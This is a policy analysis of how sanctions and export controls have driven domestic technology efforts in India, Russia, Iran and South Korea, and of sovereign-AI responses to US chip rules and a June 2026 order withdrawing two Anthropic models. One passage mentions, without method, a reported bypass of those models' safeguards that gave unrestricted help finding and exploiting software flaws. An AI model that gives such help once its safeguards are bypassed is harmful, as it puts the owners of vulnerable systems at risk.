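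C-DAC survived the return of American computers, partly by using American parts. It built one PARAM with processors from Sun Microsystems and the next with IBM's, according to Computerworld. In 2015 the government launched the 45-billion-rupee National Supercomputing Mission, which had installed 37 systems by August 2025 (Press Information Bureau's *National Supercomputing Mission Powers India's Research Ecosystem with 37 Systems, 40 Petaflops* (2025)). In an answer to Parliament, the government called the newest PARAMs indigenous because C-DAC designs their servers and Indian companies assemble them, but their processors come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. C-DAC's best machine ranked 245th in the world on the June 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers.

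The American refusals helped create an institution that has lasted almost forty years and trained many engineers. It has never had to make a processor that can replace Intel's, because nobody stopped it from buying Intel processors.

### Russia: domestic designs from foreign factories

Russia's programme to replace foreign software began after the first Western sanctions over Crimea in 2014, when foreign products accounted for 64 percent of the country's software spending. From 2016, state bodies generally had to buy from a register of approved Russian software. Companies could register products built on foreign open-source code, because such code carries no licence fees. Registrations rose sharply around 2020, after the government announced that it would limit a tax exemption to registered software. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues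 that companies were mostly rearranging their legal structures and writing little new code. Many companies therefore had a reason to support the policy but little incentive to improve their products.

Russian engineers designed the country's two well-known processor families, Elbrus and Baikal, but TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped shipments after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, leaving more than 300,000 Baikal processors stranded. That December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, admitted that Russia had no factory able to make them, according to Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering 'Russian' Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022). Russian companies had produced only 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed chips that year.

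Russia's chip designers have since found some way to get chips made. Baikal Electronics had planned to produce 600,000 server processors a year by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite restrictions, Russia allegedly finds new way to produce sanctioned 48-core Baikal-S*. Exovera (2025) found Russian press reports that 1,000 had arrived in November 2024 from an undisclosed source. In June 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that Elbrus deliveries had resumed from a factory in a "friendly country", and www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service* (2026) reported that they included thousands of server chips and dozens of laptop chips. A Baikal representative thought Russia might assemble one of the company's processors itself in seven or eight years, if someone there could build a lithography machine (www1.ru's *In 7-8 years* (2026)).

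Russian chipmakers still compete for state money despite these failures. According to the Russian news site Bloknot (2026), Russian websites ran hostile articles about domestic processors in spring 2026, and rival makers insisted that their own chips were more Russian. Bloknot described the makers as fighting over the industry ministry's subsidies when they should have been developing processors.

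Two studies of Russian companies seem to disagree about how sanctions affected them. *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost* (Nigmatulina, 2023) compared more than 900 companies that Western governments sanctioned by name between 2014 and 2020 with other companies in the same industries. The sanctioned companies had an estimated 31 to 38 percent more capital and about a fifth more revenue than they would have had without sanctions. They also received more credit and became more likely to win state contracts and subsidies.

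Many of these companies were state-owned or politically connected, and already had more capital than they could use well. The additional money therefore lowered Russia's overall productivity by a third of a percent to 1 percent. Nigmatulina concludes that the state more than compensated the targeted companies at everyone else's expense.

In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) studied the bans imposed after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which were much broader and covered 36 percent of Russia's imports by value. They compared companies that had imported the banned products with companies that had not. Revenue at the importers fell by 14 percent relative to the others, and by nearly 20 percent in science and technology. The importers also became less likely to win state contracts, and the value of their contracts fell by 31 percent. Competitors and new companies did not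 make up for the lost output.

The two studies covered different kinds of companies. A well-connected company on a sanctions list could expect the state to rescue it, but an ordinary manufacturer that had relied on German machinery could not. The state also had less money to spare in 2022 than in 2014 because it was paying for a war. Together, the studies suggest how a government keeps its coalition together under narrow sanctions and how much harder that is when a ban affects thousands of companies.

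Nivorozhkin's *Sectoral Adaptation and Strategic Resilience* (2026) examined listed Russian companies from 2014 to 2021 and found that state ownership or strategic status did not consistently protect them. Keerati's *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions* found that financial sanctions strengthened their targets compared with other Russian companies, but only in the sense that the targets shrank less.

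Russian companies mostly responded to the 2022 bans by finding new routes to the same goods. Imports of banned products from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by about 138 percent, and Egorov and colleagues traced nearly all of the increase to goods made elsewhere. About two-thirds of the increase came from the countries that had imposed the bans. Rerouting made up for only about half of the loss, and total imports of the banned products fell by 27 percent. Traders profit from smuggling and resale and have no interest in a Russian replacement.

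Russia has also turned to China as an alternative source of AI. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its language models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and says this cost up to 90 percent less than starting from scratch. Yandex and Sber reportedly use Chinese models in their products too. A Russian company can now sell an AI system as domestic without training one, much as software companies did with foreign open-source code.

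### Iran: a policy that favoured insiders

Iran's policy of replacing imports with local goods predates the 1979 revolution. The Shah's government protected factories that used imported technology and materials to make consumer goods for the home market, and the revolutionaries who overthrew it kept the policy, according to Phenomenal World (2026). When the United States tightened sanctions in 2010, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, announced a "resistance economy" that would promote local production. Little changed until the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018. Iran then banned imports of more than 1,300 goods to save foreign currency and make manufacturers use more local parts (Phenomenal World (2025)).

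The main beneficiaries of sanctions in Iran were already close to power. Khatam al-Anbiya, the engineering arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began winning large state contracts in the 1990s, often without competitive bidding, according to Euronews (2026). The Guards and the revolutionary foundations now control the most important parts of the economy, and Clingendael's *Beyond the IRGC* (2025) argues that repeated sanctions strengthened them. IRAM Center adds that sanctions left less room for independent private companies. These are analysts' judgments, and they can't be tested against an Iran without sanctions. But they fit Jones's finding that sanctions in Myanmar concentrated wealth among the rulers' associates.

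The resulting industries can supply much of what Iranians need, but few could compete abroad. Clingendael's *The limit of Iran's industrial resilience* describes goods that are inefficient, outdated and too expensive, and uses the economist Branko Milanovic's phrase "technologically regressive import substitution". Its example is a short-bonnet truck made by Iran Khodro, a leading domestic manufacturer. In 2017, while sanctions were eased under the nuclear agreement, the company said it would stop making the truck and build modern ones with Daimler. The United States reimposed sanctions the next year and Daimler left. Iran Khodro had chosen a foreign partner as soon as it could get one, so its earlier reliance on local designs is little evidence of what its managers preferred.

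Weapons are the main exception. Iran makes Shahed drones for about $20,000 to $50,000 each, a price Western manufacturers struggle to match, according to ORF Middle East. But the drones contain foreign chips, which Iranian buyers obtain through intermediaries by misrepresenting where the goods come from and what licences they need.

Iran would find it harder to smuggle in hardware for homegrown AI than parts for drones. A drone needs a few cheap components, and a box of them is easy to hide. Training a large model takes thousands of expensive processors working together in one place, and larger shipments are easier to detect. Iranian developers could avoid most of that cost by adapting open-weight models, as T-Bank did in Russia. Iran would then have AI that no foreign government could switch off, but little reason to build an industry that makes such models.

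### What separates the four cases

| | Industry already in place | Other suppliers | Who gained | When foreign products returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | World-class chipmakers and capable chemical companies | Belgium, Taiwan, the United States | Chemical companies that supply exporters | Dependence on Japan kept falling |
| India | Skilled engineers in state laboratories | Makers of ordinary processors | C-DAC and other laboratories | Several laboratories wanted Crays again |
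| Russia | Chip designers without advanced factories | China, and resellers in friendly countries | Politically connected companies | They have not returned |
| Iran | Protected factories and an arms industry | China, and smugglers | The Guards and the foundations | Its truck maker chose Daimler |

The four countries differ in at least four ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. But the cases are evidence against some simple explanations.

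The number of demanding buyers in a country seems to matter more than the size of its population. South Korea, the least populous of the four, came closest to producing real substitutes, although ORF Middle East expects countries with large domestic markets to withstand restrictions better. A South Korean chemical company could sell to two of the world's largest chipmakers, whereas Russia's processor designers had a market of tens of thousands of machines a year, too small to repay the cost of an advanced factory. China has the market that Russia lacked, with several companies that each buy hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

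Existing skill also mattered. South Korean companies already made related chemicals, and Indian engineers already knew how to link processors. Russia's designers were competent too, but the country was many years from having a factory that could make their designs. The importance of existing skill agrees with the patent evidence from China, where sanctions did the least harm in fields already close to the American level. China is in a better position than Russia was because it has the chipmaker SMIC.

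Foreign substitutes help a country under a technology ban, but they also weaken its lobby for domestic products. South Korean buyers turned to Belgium, Indian engineers to Sun and IBM, and Russian engineers to Alibaba, so domestic companies did not get those orders. Chinese buyers of AI chips have fewer foreign suppliers to choose from because the foreign direct product rule covers most of the world's advanced factories. China, unlike Russia, also has no larger friendly power to turn to. The breadth of the American controls is therefore one reason they may have created a stronger coalition for domestic products in China than narrower bans did elsewhere.

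Solingen's distinction between exporters and protected insiders explains much of the difference in quality. South Korea's new suppliers joined a supply chain that had to satisfy foreign customers, so the government could promote domestic chemicals without closing the economy. In Iran and Russia, the gains went largely to companies that sold at home and relied on the state for contracts. China has both kinds of company. Its leading toolmakers have begun to compete abroad, while its AI chip designers earn most of their money at home, where Nvidia has mostly left the market.

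The cases of India and Iran also suggest that buyers can quickly stop supporting domestic technology once foreign products return. South Korea is the exception, probably because its companies had substitutes good enough to keep. When Washington offered Chinese technology companies the H200, they behaved like the Indian laboratories and ordered as many as they could. But Beijing has so far kept most of Nvidia's chips out, whereas India let Cray back in over C-DAC's objections.

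## Have American controls built support for homegrown AI outside China?

Washington has also restricted AI exports to countries it considers friends. A January 2025 rule would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, but it never took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. That order ended within three weeks. Both measures gave advocates of homegrown AI a better argument, but many of these countries' governments also asked for more American technology.

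### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before it left office. The aim was to let American chips spread around the world without reaching China through other countries. According to Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), written for CSIS, the rule put countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips without limit.
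- Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could buy a limited number.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had almost no chance of getting a licence.

Each country in the middle tier could buy at most the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100s in total until the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the limit. A government could double its country's limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance, which rose to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Officials would look closely at whether the company had cut ties to Chinese suppliers.

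BIS set the limit in computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips of each new generation. Harithas calculates that 50,000 H100s have as much computing power as about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,000 GB300s.

The rule also covered closed-weight models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a level GPT-4 had not reached. Companies would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to most countries, even if they had trained it outside the United States on American chips. An Indian company could have designed and trained a model itself and still needed Washington's permission to export it, unless it published the weights.

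Harithas thought this exemption would push middle-tier countries towards open models, where Chinese developers are the most active. He also predicted that some of these countries might jointly build their own modest AI supply chain. This prediction was never tested because the Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

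### India and Europe ask for better treatment

Ajai Chowdhry, founder of the technology company HCL, compared the rule to earlier American controls on space and atomic technology, which he said Indian engineers had overcome by creating their own. He wanted the government to raise its maximum grant for chip designers from 300 million rupees to as much as 1.5 billion, and to open the scheme to all Indian companies.

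Ashok Chandak, the head of India's semiconductor trade association, was calmer. He expected little effect in the short term and thought India was well placed to get licences. Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls*, which quotes both men, says the government plans for a little over 10,000 processors, about a fifth of the limit.

In April 2025 Carnegie India, a think tank, brought together Indian and American officials, company representatives and lawyers. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that most of the Indian participants thought the rule would keep American companies from building data centres in India, and that they objected to it because they wanted more American investment. Participants recommended higher limits for large, friendly countries and a promise not to put export controls on open-weight models.

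The rule also put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier. Members of the European Parliament complained that this divided the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the limits would hold back data centres in countries like Poland and might force them to import the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, in a *Joint Statement* for the European Commission, asked Washington to let the whole EU buy chips without limits.

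Research on sanctions would predict these reactions. The affected countries had no chipmaker that could take Nvidia's customers, so almost nobody stood to profit from being shielded from foreign competition. These countries could also hope to get the limits lifted by lobbying a new administration.

### Chips in return for leaving Chinese suppliers

In the Gulf, American pressure turned buyers away from Chinese suppliers. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025, two days after BIS withdrew the diffusion rule, Donald Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build with American companies. The diffusion rule would have offered companies throughout the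 middle tier a similar bargain, since breaking with Chinese suppliers would have improved their chances of a larger chip allowance.

G42 could accept these terms because no powerful group in the UAE made a rival chip. It gave up some Chinese equipment and got a supply of better chips, which the October 2022 controls never offered China. The deal strengthened people who want AI data centres in the UAE, and they now have a strong interest in good relations with Washington.

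Malaysia's data-centre companies also depend on American chips, but they have Chinese customers. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, by March 2026 ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud on a Malaysian project costing more than $2.5 billion, with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such companies lose if Washington restricts either the chips or the customers, as it did in November 2026. Malaysian replacements for Nvidia's chips don't exist, and they wouldn't help these companies if they did.

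### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave users unrestricted help with finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

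According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had issued three opinions since 2009 saying that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS this power explicitly, which suggests that legislators doubted BIS already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

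If that reasoning stands, Washington could cut off many other online services. The order also hurt foreign customers faster than chip controls do. A data centre can keep using the chips it has after a ban on chip sales, but an order like this one immediately cuts off a hospital or bank that uses a model over the internet.

On June 26 the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, starting with American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the whole order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day.

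### What foreign governments said and did

French politicians reacted most strongly. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said four days after the order that France "must have its own tools". He announced that civil servants would get an assistant based on models from Mistral, a French AI developer. He also said the domestic intelligence service had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American data-analysis firm Palantir. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still fully in effect.

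Candidates for the 2027 presidential election, from the far-left Jean-Luc Mélenchon to the conservative Bruno Retailleau, also used the order to argue for French independence in AI. Support from both left and right makes this position more likely to survive a change of government.

President Emmanuel Macron was meanwhile trying to regain access to the American models. At the G7 summit that week, he talked with the heads of Anthropic and other companies about giving "trusted partners" access (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). The European Commission also sought both access and less dependence on foreign technology. Its technology chief, Virkkunen, called for the "swift adoption" of laws to reduce that dependence (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). She also raised the ban with the Trump administration in Washington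 (PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*).

The order had an unusually direct effect in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes calls to use open-source and Chinese models, and a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. That is about 25 times the yearly budget of the existing IndiaAI Mission, which had about 100 billion rupees for five years.

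The government's response was smaller. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reported that it had started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' most advanced ones.

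In October, after access to Anthropic's models had returned, George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, was still saying that the country needed its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems, according to Stan (2026) in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. The argument therefore outlasted the ban, as the shared-warning explanation predicts.

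Budgets and purchasing rules have changed less than speeches. The table shows how closely the main measures follow the June order.

| Measure | Timing | Link to the order |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws on chips, cloud computing and AI | Commission proposed them on June 3 | They came first, but the order gave the Commission a reason to ask for speed |
| French assistant based on Mistral | Announced on June 16 | Lecornu cited the order, though preparation probably began earlier |
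| Indian infrastructure strategy | June, after the order | Direct |
| Indian preference for domestic models | Under discussion in November | Plausible |
| British Sovereign AI contracts | First awards in December | Unclear |

The £180 million British scheme awarded its first contracts to two British companies, Doubleword and Arondite. *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) reports that suppliers keep their intellectual property, which makes the contracts more valuable to them. But the scheme is worth about a fifteenth of the $3.5 billion that Mistral was reportedly trying to raise in June.

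The EU's plans are much larger and less certain. The Commission wants total investment of €422 billion over a decade but hasn't settled how to finance it. Under the proposed rules, only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The European Parliament and member states must still agree on the laws.

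### Who supports sovereign AI, and who resists it

Sovereign AI means AI chips, data centres or models that no foreign government can switch off. Domestic model developers gain most directly from policies that promote it. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a "huge" rise in enquiries after the order. Florian Douetteau, who runs the French AI company Dataiku, called it a "fantastic moment" for Europe. Mistral was already marketing itself as a supplier that would not suddenly disappear.

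Politicians who focus on security are natural supporters of homegrown AI, since armed forces and intelligence agencies have the most to fear if American technology is cut off. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described AI capability as the central question for national defence.

Nvidia is an unlikely member of these coalitions. Christoph (2026) points out in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that its CEO, Jensen Huang, has urged governments since February 2024 to produce their own AI. Nvidia sells most of the chips a country would need to do so. China's self-sufficiency coalition wants to replace Nvidia, but Nvidia can profit from helping similar coalitions win elsewhere.

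Some opponents doubt that catching up is worth the cost. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggested that Europe build smaller, more efficient models and cooperate with like-minded countries. She thought talk of a race benefited the companies developing AI. European researchers disagreed about whether to invest jointly or secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

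The United States has opposed sovereign AI as well. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, said pressure from Washington had led the European Commission to weaken its plans to favour European suppliers. Her campaign would gain from stronger rules, so she isn't neutral.

Douetteau said a reasonable company could no longer rely on a single model from another country, but it could add a second supplier without giving up the first. This makes a cutoff much less damaging. In the earlier insurance example, if a backup supplier reduced the loss from 240 to 20, domestic products would become worth buying at a 75 percent risk of a cutoff instead of 20 percent. An intelligence agency or air force may have no acceptable foreign backup, which helps explain why France and India have concentrated on sensitive government work.

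### Motives that have little to do with export controls

Many sovereign AI programmes began before Washington restricted anything they used. India's 100-billion-rupee AI mission was already under way when the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule. The European Parliament had replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, over concerns about personal data. Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft's systems. According to Nolan, Trump's tariffs and his demand for Greenland had already made Europeans see their dependence on American technology as a weakness.

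Some projects would make sense even if every American supplier were reliable, because they have goals that a foreign supplier could not fully meet. Swiss universities trained Apertus, a public model, so that anyone could use and build on it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, made a speech dataset for its own language and licensed it on terms that keep the benefits in the community.

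The June order probably affected how urgently politicians pursued these programmes more than whether they wanted them. Its effect is clearest where officials changed course soon afterwards, as Indian officials did on infrastructure. It is hardest to see in Mistral's fundraising, because Bloomberg reported the talks before the order.

### Does AI built on foreign technology count as homegrown?

Most of these programmes buy American chips. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes the same problem with the software and platforms that Indian developers use. Whether such a programme counts as homegrown depends on which kind of cutoff the country fears.

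A government that runs its own model on Nvidia chips is well protected against an order like the one in June, because the model is on its own machines. It is much less protected against a rule like the one in January 2025. Its data centre would keep working, but the government might not be able to expand it or replace worn-out chips. A downloaded open-weight model from China offers similar protection, but its users still depend on a Chinese company for better versions. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) suggests that governments might well choose Chinese code, but participants in the Carnegie India meeting preferred American open-weight models to ones they considered "untrusted but accessible".

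Christoph's stricter test is whether the spending gives a government more bargaining power. He thinks Apertus may be good research but fails this test, because Switzerland published the model and has nothing to withhold. Buying from several suppliers can preserve the option to switch for a fraction of the cost of building at home, as long as the buyer has tested switching.

India spreads its public support for AI thinly. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 Indian models to support and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The projects had received about 9.3 million processor-hours in total, less than the 10 million or more that went into Apertus alone. On average, each project received the equivalent of four or five processors running for a year.

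Dependence on foreign chips also determines what the new coalitions ask for. In China, a ban on American chips sent customers to Huawei and Cambricon, which now have a reason to keep Nvidia out. Mistral and India's Sarvam benefit when governments favour domestic models, but would be hurt if their governments also shut out American chips. In Solingen's terms, they belong to hybrid coalitions, which want protection for models and open trade in chips.

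The Indian government plans to take a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. If it also steers defence contracts to Indian models, the value of its stake will depend partly on keeping foreign models out of those contracts and partly on Sarvam's continued access to foreign chips.
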